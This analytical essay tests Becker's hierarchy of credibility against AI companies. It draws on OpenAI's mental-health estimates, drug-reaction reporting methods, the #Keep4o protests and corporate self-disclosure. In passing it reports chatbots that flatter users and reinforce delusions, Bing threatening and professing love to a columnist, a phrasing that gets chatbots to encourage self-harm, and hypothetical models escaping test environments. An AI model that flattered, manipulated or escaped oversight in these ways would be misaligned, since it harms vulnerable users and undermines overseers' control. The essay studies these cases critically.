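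The clinicians who doubted OpenAI's account in the *New York Times* had in mind everyone prone to delusional thinking. At 5% to 15% of 800 million users, that would be 40 to 120 million people. OpenAI counted only users who showed signs in a particular week, and such a count can miss people. Brooks's delusion took the form of a mathematical theory, so a detector that looks for talk of voices or persecution might have missed him. Experts don't fully agree on these cases either, and clinicians reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time when OpenAI asked them whether the model's replies were desirable.

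Like the press count, the estimates don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, and some may have got useful help. A comparison over time would be more informative. If the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania had fallen from 0.12% in May 2025, when ChatGPT was more sycophantic, to 0.07%, that would suggest that the model's behaviour mattered, but the October announcement covers only the later period. OpenAI also cautioned that its future measurements may not be directly comparable, because its methods will change. ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users by 2026. The same shares would then mean 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with heightened attachment, but OpenAI has replaced its models since the October estimates and the shares may well have changed.

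The estimates deserve more weight than any number of letters in judging how common these signs are. But they come from OpenAI, which has the most to lose from a high figure, and nobody outside the company can repeat the count without access to the conversations. An independent assessor could check the count by labelling a random sample of a few thousand flagged and unflagged users, though catching the rare cases that the detector missed would take a much larger sample.

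### How medicine handles suspected side effects

Drug regulators have long dealt with reports that they can't verify one by one. Health professionals in Britain have used Yellow Cards to report suspected drug reactions to the regulator since 1964. The scheme began after thalidomide, a drug that women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. Most reactions still go unreported. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* cites an estimate that the regulator receives reports of only 10% of serious reactions and 2% to 4% of the others.

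Regulators get round part of this problem by comparing reports with other reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple method for doing so with Yellow Card data. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of a drug's reports that mention a certain reaction, divided by the share of all other drugs' reports that mention it. With invented numbers:

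| Reports about | Mention insomnia | Don't mention insomnia | Total | Share with insomnia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 270 | 300 | 10% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 | 2% |

The ratio is 10% divided by 2%, which is 5. It can be calculated without knowing how many people took drug X. It would also stay the same if people reported only a tenth of their reactions, as long as they underreported all reactions equally.

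A high ratio is a signal, meaning a reason to look more closely. When Evans and colleagues applied the method to a large set of unverified suspicions reported from 1996 to 1998, they found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were side effects doctors already knew about and 13% probably came from the patient's illness. The other 17%, about 82 signals, needed further investigation, which is a manageable number.

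An AI company could calculate the same ratio. If 12 of 400 complaints about a new model mentioned delusions, and 50 of 10,000 complaints about its other models did, the shares would be 3% and 0.5% and the ratio would be 6. The company would have to record which model each user had been talking to, because users often don't know.

News coverage can distort these reports, but a Dutch case suggests that it may distort reporting odds ratios less than the number of reports. In March 2007 the television programme *Radar* raised doubts about statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, to an audience of about two million. *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio* (van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2009) compared patients' reports from before and after the broadcast. The Dutch reporting centre had received 154 patient reports about statins in the almost four years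 before it, and received 251 in the four months after.

The researchers used the reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the proportional reporting ratio. Across pairs of statin and side effect, the ratios before and after the broadcast were strongly correlated (0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But muscle pain rose from 34% of the statin reports to 44%, and joint pain from 10% to 19%. The researchers found no significant change for the other complaints the programme had mentioned, such as depression and memory loss, but they had few reports of these and could have missed a moderate rise.

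The Dutch result is a reason not to dismiss complaints that arrive after a news story. A company should distrust a sudden jump in their number, but it can still learn from what they describe, especially anything the story left out.

### What patients added

Britain began accepting reports from patients in October 2005, which made it possible to compare them with reports from professionals. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) examined all 26,129 reports from the first two years, about a fifth of them from patients.

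| | Patients | Health professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 5,180 | 20,949 |
| Reports with at least one reaction that the regulator classed as serious | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Reports of a reaction that led to hospital | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Typical (median) length of the description | 45 words | 15 words |
| Descriptions that mention the effect on the patient's life | 47% | 12% |
| Typical (median) delay before reporting | 104 days | 28 days |

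The figures for delay are unreliable because more than 60% of the patient reports lacked the necessary dates. But the reports clearly included more than trivial complaints, and they often described distress that professionals left out or mentioned only briefly.

The two groups' reports also overlapped little, with only about one in ten drug-reaction pairs appearing in both. Professionals' reports produced more signals, 1,939 compared with 649, and a larger share of those signals concerned serious reactions. Pooling the reports produced 508 signals that neither group's reports had produced alone. Of these, 47 concerned serious reactions that the official product information did not list.

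Pooling also made some signals disappear. Hazell, Cornelius and colleagues, in *How do patients contribute to signal detection?*, counted 278 that showed up in one group's reports but not in the combined set, including 12 for potentially serious reactions missing from the product information. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Reports that mention nightmares | Drug Y | All other drugs | Ratio |
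|---|---|---|---|
| From patients | 10 of 100 (10%) | 100 of 5,000 (2%) | 5 |
| From professionals | 2 of 900 (0.2%) | 200 of 20,000 (1%) | 0.2 |
| Pooled | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 300 of 25,000 (1.2%) | 1 |

Patients have noticed something about drug Y, but it is hidden in the combined reports because professionals submitted more of them. Hazell and colleagues suggest analysing the two groups' reports both together and separately. An AI company could do the same with reports from users, relatives and clinicians, for much the same reason it should record which raters disagreed.

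These results fit Becker's later view that people at different levels each know something the others don't. They don't support giving every report equal weight, since professionals found more of the serious signals. They also don't prove that patient reports made medicines safer. A signal may turn out to be false, and Avery and colleagues' top priority for future research was a study of what regulators did in response.

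They also found that only 8.5% of 2,028 adults surveyed had heard of the scheme. Among patients who had used it, 61% would have liked to hear back about their report, but 96% said they would report again. So people may be more willing to help than companies assume.

### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI systems

Most recent proposals for reporting flaws in AI borrow from software security, where outsiders have reported faults to companies for decades. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, recommends three things that security researchers already have in some form. The first is a standard report, recording details such as the system's version, what went wrong and whom it might affect. The second is a programme at each company to accept reports of many kinds of flaw, with a promise from the company not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good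 faith. The third is a shared centre to pass reports on to every company whose systems may have the same flaw.

The shared centre would be especially useful because flaws often carry over from one model to another. If a certain phrasing gets one chatbot to encourage self-harm, it may well work on rival chatbots, but Google might not hear about it if a user reports it only to OpenAI. A centre that collected reports about many companies' models could also calculate proportional reporting ratios across them, which no company can do using only its own complaints.

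Longpre and colleagues mainly have outside researchers in mind, and the security model suits them because a reporter's rank hardly matters when a security team can repeat the attack. The Yellow Card is a better model for harms that nobody can reproduce, because a reporter needs only a suspicion and the evidence comes from the pattern across many reports. The two could share one form, with an optional section for the steps that reproduce the fault and another for what happened to the person.

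The form would also need protection against abuse. A rival company or an angry group of users could submit thousands of false reports, which chatbots make easy to write. Asking for a transcript would help, since the company could check it against its own records, but users would have to give up some privacy, and people without a transcript should still be able to report. A centre could accept both kinds of report and calculate the ratios with and without the unverified ones.

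## Where Becker's argument fits AI companies badly

Becker drew his examples from hospitals, prisons and schools. A company that sells a chatbot differs from these institutions in what it needs from the people below it, what it knows about them, and who has authority over it. Some of these differences weaken his argument and others strengthen it. His argument hardly applies to forecasts of catastrophe.

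### Keeping users and investors

The officials in Becker's essay have to defend their record when they can't fully deliver the results expected of them. But a prison warden doesn't compete for inmates or answer to shareholders who expect growth every year. OpenAI has a record to defend too, and it also needs people to keep using ChatGPT and investors to keep paying for chips, data centres and staff. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a company worth $500 billion in late 2025 and under enormous pressure to justify that valuation.

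In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four employees told reporters he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A safety measure that reduces use makes a goal like this harder to meet. Suppose a product has 100 daily users, its managers want 105, and a reminder to take breaks would drive one user away. The company would then have to win six new users instead of five. The team that wants the reminder has to argue against a target that all their colleagues know about, even if nobody doubts the accounts of harm behind the proposal.

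There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI weakened a safeguard to meet the goal. In the same month, the company released its update for users in distress and published its prevalence estimates. But Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let users choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries conclude that OpenAI is looking for a setting that attracts more users without sending some of them into a spiral, though nobody has shown that such a setting exists.

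Commercial pressure weakens Becker's explanation because it can account for inaction by managers who neither lie nor disbelieve anyone. It also gives a company a reason to listen that a warden lacks. Turley raised the alarm because users were unhappy. The company listened quickly to complaints that ChatGPT had become cold, and fixing that would probably increase use. It has more reason to resist a complaint if fixing the problem would reduce use, even if a senior executive makes the complaint.

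### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Unlike prisoners, ChatGPT's users can leave, by cancelling a subscription or switching to another chatbot. This should weaken the hierarchy of credibility, since a company that ignores its customers may lose them. But the company learns very little when a user leaves, because someone who stops using ChatGPT after a breakdown looks much like someone who got bored. A user who has become dependent on it may also be the least able to leave.

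On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 agreed with users less readily and challenged delusions. Many people found it colder and protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts on X over nine days that August. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, 13% expressed a dependence on it for work or other tasks, and 6% expressed both. One user, whose companion was named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice: people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Few of the protesters wrote about moving to another service. They believed that their companion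 existed only inside OpenAI's model, so complaining seemed to be their only option.

Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also demanded rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced", 16 demanded rights. Lai treats this last figure as suggestive because there were so few posts.

The second protest did not stop OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that it had brought GPT-4o back after feedback from some paying users, that this feedback had shaped the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. A petition against the shutdown gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to Eastern Eye.

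Other people had wanted the model gone. The Decoder reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has compiled roughly 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. Lawyers for bereaved families called the retirement "an important victory". Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day before a judge allowed 13 lawsuits to proceed together, and attributes it to a wish to avoid liability ahead of a likely stock market listing. If so, concern for investors helped the families this time. But the timing is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have had several reasons.

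It is hard to say which of these groups speaks from the bottom, though the protesters say they do. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) presents GPT-4o as an aid for disabled and neurodivergent people. In the movement's own survey of 604 users, 47% of those who used the model for accessibility said their therapists viewed this positively, and none reported a negative view. People who love a model are more likely to answer a survey about saving it, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general. But the benefit is plausible. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, says in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that isolated or neurodivergent people could use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills, and that some users might grieve for it as they would for a friend.

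The movement also accuses OpenAI's staff of contempt. It cites a researcher who wrote of GPT-4o "I hope it dies soon" and an employee who advertised a "funeral" for the model on a San Francisco beach. The movement picked these posts to support its case, and a few employees' jokes don't show how managers decided to retire the model. But if such contempt was common among the people who read users' complaints, it would be better evidence for Becker's hierarchy than the retirement, which has other explanations.

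Alvin Gouldner raised this kind of difficulty in his 1968 reply to Becker, translated into Spanish as *El sociólogo como partisano* (Gouldner, 2023). He asked how anyone can recognise an underdog, since every subordinate has subordinates of his own. He saw no special virtue in being weak. He favoured listening to people at the bottom because others are less likely to know about their suffering and because much of it is probably avoidable.

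By that test, someone who is still in a delusion and has no relative, lawyer or online campaign to help them ranks lowest. Such a person may well have signed the petition. Someone who posts that GPT-4o saved their life may have been helped by the model, harmed by it, or both. If a company dismissed all these posts as symptoms, it would be treating its users as Becker's hospital treated its patients, but if it accepted them all at face value, it would be ignoring the 300 cases. Comparing the number of signatures with the number of cases doesn't help, because signing a petition takes a minute and recovering from a psychosis can take months.

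The disagreement weakens Becker's argument as a guide to action, because the argument gives a company a reason to hear both groups but no way to choose between them. The first protest also succeeded under favourable conditions. The protesters were numerous, many were paying customers, and they were asking OpenAI to sell them something it already had. Allan Brooks, by contrast, had asked for a warning to other users. Lai suggests easing such conflicts with archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Optional access would also leave the old model available to the people it might hurt.

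### Records that only the company holds

The argument over GPT-4o included a dispute about a number that outsiders could not check, which OpenAI could easily have settled. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated that OpenAI's figure of 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, the total would be 800,000. The #keep4o movement objected that most users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o, so OpenAI should have given the share of paying customers instead. With a hypothetical 20 million paying customers, 100,000 people would be 0.5% of them and 800,000 would be 4%.

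A sociologist in Becker's hospital could sit on the ward and talk to every patient, and later to the doctors. Nobody can do this with ChatGPT, because its users are scattered across the world. Outsiders have to rely on people who come forward or post in public. Lai acknowledges that this leaves out, among others, everyone who wrote in another language, used another platform or said nothing. OpenAI could compare the conversations of all GPT-4o's users before and after the switch, but the assessors it admits to its offices see only the records it agrees to show them.

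Becker thought that people often merely presume that those at the top have the fullest picture. An AI company does have a nearly complete record of what its product said, which strengthens the part of his argument about information. It also makes the company's word harder to challenge, whether or not it deserves more trust. The record doesn't include what users did afterward, but the company can still describe millions of conversations while its critics describe fifty.

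Users can prove what a chatbot told them more easily than most of Becker's subordinates could prove their complaints. A prisoner who complains about a guard usually has only his word, whereas Brooks had a transcript of every message. But users can't prove how often the chatbot tells other people the same thing.

A company could reduce this imbalance without handing over its records. For example, it could send 10,000 randomly chosen users an invitation from a university, which would interview those who accepted and ask them to share their conversations, without telling the company who had replied. Some of the most distressed users would ignore the invitation, but the sample would still be much better than one made up of people who had contacted a reporter. Until someone does this, it would help if researchers followed Becker's advice and stated whose point of view they had taken, for example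 the prisoners' and not the guards'. That would make both a victims' group's count of delusions and a survey by the model's admirers easier to interpret.

### Companies that publish their own failures

Becker's claim that officials usually have to lie does not predict that so much of the evidence against AI companies would come from the companies themselves. OpenAI said its April 2025 update was the wrong call. It also published its estimates of users in distress and the worse self-harm results for GPT-5.6. Anthropic published the subjects in which Claude flatters people most. Becker's defenders could describe each publication as a subtler kind of concealment, but then no evidence could count against his claim.

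Part of the explanation may be that AI companies, unlike prisons, replace their products every few months. They sell each new model by comparing it with the last one, so admitting that GPT-4o flattered people also helps OpenAI advertise GPT-5. This doesn't explain the GPT-5.6 result, which concerned the model OpenAI was about to sell.

At least four motives could lead a company to publish bad news about itself, and they predict somewhat different behaviour:

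| Motive | What the company would publish | What would count against this motive |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Faults that outsiders would never have found, followed by costly changes | Silence about faults that are expensive to fix |
| Reputation | Faults that outsiders know about or will soon discover, usually along with a remedy | Early disclosure of an unknown fault that has no remedy |
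| Regulation | Whatever a law or code requires, from the date it applies | Equal openness before the rule existed or outside its scope |
| Advertising of power | Dangerous abilities, which suggest an impressive product | Equal openness about dull failures, such as flattery |

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates did not make ChatGPT look powerful. The company published them two months after the Raine family sued, alongside news of an improved model, which is consistent with concern for its reputation. But nobody outside OpenAI could have produced the figures, and publishing them gave reporters a damaging number to quote, so sincere concern is still a reasonable explanation.

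The announcement that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks is easier to read as advertising, because a model that dangerous must also be very capable. But OpenAI also paused part of its training, which would be an expensive way to advertise, and it could hardly have kept the Hugging Face breach quiet. Regulation is the clearest motive for the Frontier Governance Framework.

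Separating the motives properly would require a full list of a company's findings, including those it did not publish. A court could obtain one through discovery, or an assessor could ask for it. Suppose the list for one year contained 60 unfavourable results, and outsiders already knew about 30 of them. If the company had published 27 of the results outsiders knew about but only 6 of the others, reputation would be the most likely motive. If the motive were sincere concern, the gap should be much smaller. A similar comparison between dangerous abilities and everyday failures could test whether the motive was advertising, but it would have to exclude results that the company was required to report by law or under its own framework.

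It would also help to know why OpenAI now publishes less about sycophancy. If it dropped the scores because they had got worse, that would count against sincere concern, but not if it had found the old test misleading and was working on a better one. Both motives can also be present, since a researcher may write up a result out of concern and an executive may approve it because it will look good.

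AI companies publish research that is critical of themselves, which is serious evidence against Becker's claim about lying. They may still be more open about what a model does than about who is to blame for it, which would support a narrower version of his claim. OpenAI published its estimate of how many of its users were suicidal, and a few weeks later denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death. But almost any defendant would deny responsibility, and OpenAI did admit to a bad decision when it said the April launch was the wrong call.

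### Harms that nobody has lived through

A patient in Becker's hospital knows something about it from being on the ward. Nobody has been through an engineered pandemic, so a company has to rely on experts' scenarios, and it prefers a virologist to a member of the public because of what the virologist knows. There are no victims' accounts for the company to ignore. Becker's argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to the catastrophes that dominate the safety frameworks.

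Becker's argument still partly applies, because people have often experienced smaller incidents that resemble a catastrophe. The staff of Hugging Face can describe finding another company's models in their systems, and the OpenAI employees who had warned about security can say which weaknesses they saw beforehand. Similarly, women who took thalidomide could not have told a regulator about the next dangerous drug, but their experience helped to show why regulators should collect reports of harm.

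People observed emotional dependence on chatbots years before the crises of 2025. Users of the companion app Replika were describing it in 2020. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in 2023, the chatbot made threats and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. OpenAI's staff then discussed how such models might manipulate people. In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended.

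Experts also predicted part of the problem. A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had both expert forecasts and first-hand accounts to draw on, but its release process still had no such test in April 2025. The experts had standing, which counts against rank as the main explanation for the missing test.

Near misses are better evidence of how something goes wrong than of how bad it could get. If models had escaped their test environments 20 times without a disaster, the chance of disaster at each escape could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate 20 harmless escapes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. More capable models might also be more dangerous than the ones that escaped. The people who witnessed the 20 escapes could not tell how likely a disaster was in future escapes, so a company would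 still need forecasts.

Becker's argument may apply more strongly to the choice between forecasters. Readers can check a complaint about last week's conversation against the transcript, but they can't yet check a forecast about 2030. When people can't test a claim, they may rely on the reputation of whoever made it. A company could test whether its staff do this by showing them the same forecast under a senior and a junior name.

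### Who stands above the executives

Becker knew that his two ranks were a simplification. As Hammersley quotes him, "everyone has someone standing above him". In his example, a prison administrator's superiors complain about the governor and the legislature, who in turn complain about lobbyists, party machines, the public and the newspapers.

At an AI company, a product manager can blame the target for daily users, and Turley blamed competition. Executives at Google could presumably blame competition from OpenAI, so the chain of blame goes round in a circle instead of continuing upward. Every executive in it may be describing a real constraint, but none of them will seem responsible.

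Governments could break the circle, because they can bind all the companies at once. They have legal authority over executives but often know less than the executives do. For example, Anthropic declined to give a parliamentary committee the evidence it had removed from METR's report. Becker assumed that information flows to the top of an organisation, which is roughly true inside a company, but outsiders don't get that information unless someone has the power to demand it.

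Formal rank is also a poor guide inside these companies. A board is supposed to outrank a chief executive, but OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023 and rehired him within days. Safety researchers rank above users because they decide which complaints become tests, but they may be subordinates when they argue for a delay. Some employees spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries anonymously because they feared for their jobs, while others had the company's approval. This doesn't refute Becker, who treated rank as a relation between two parties. But anyone who wants to test his argument has to say in advance which dispute they mean and who ranks higher in it. Otherwise, they can pick the ranks afterwards to suit the result.

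Gouldner thought Becker had used the endless chain as an excuse, and suspected it actually stopped at a national elite. In his view, research on behalf of underdogs mostly embarrassed middle-ranking local officials, such as a prison warden or the head of a medical school. It spared the government agencies in Washington and the foundations in New York that shaped policy and paid for the research. The agencies benefited, because each study showing how badly local officials understood the people in their care strengthened the case for national control. Gouldner wanted researchers to start from the underdog's experience and use it to study the powerful.

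This is a useful warning for anyone who writes about harm from chatbots. A critic who blames the support team for its replies to Brooks is blaming people who answer many tickets under rules that somebody else wrote. Blaming Turley's team moves the blame one level higher in the company but leaves out the directors and investors who want growth. Outside testers may also find it easier to criticise a model, which the company can fix, than the business that depends on it. Assessors need the company's permission to work, and some campaign groups take money from the industry.

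Gouldner offered little evidence about motives, though. He suggested that sociologists side with underdogs because it helps their careers, but he called this a gloomy hypothesis. METR contradicted Anthropic on an important point while depending on it for access, so dependence doesn't always make critics timid. The lawsuits don't fit his account well either, since the families are suing the company rather than its support staff. He also complained that Becker's school preferred passive victims to people who fight back. The families and the #Keep4o protesters both fought back, although they wanted opposite things.

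### What survives the transfer

Becker's distinction between being heard and being believed is the part of his argument that best fits AI companies. It doesn't depend on the kind of institution, and it explains why good evidence didn't help Brooks when nobody who mattered read it. Becker's later point, that people at different levels each know something the others don't, also fits. The company's control of the conversation records makes this point more important, because neither side can easily learn what it is missing.

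Becker's account of how a situation becomes political also fits AI companies well, but it needs to allow for organisation raising the standing of groups whose demands conflict. Organisation helped both the bereaved families and the admirers of GPT-4o to get a hearing.

Becker's claim that officials usually have to lie does not hold here in its original form. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that companies resist accounts of harm that would reduce use or assign blame. That resistance comes from the companies' interests, and it could block a senior researcher's account as well as a user's. People may also feel morally bound to believe those above them, but cost and competition explain most of these cases without assuming that they do. For catastrophes that have not happened, the only question left from Becker's argument is which experts get a hearing.
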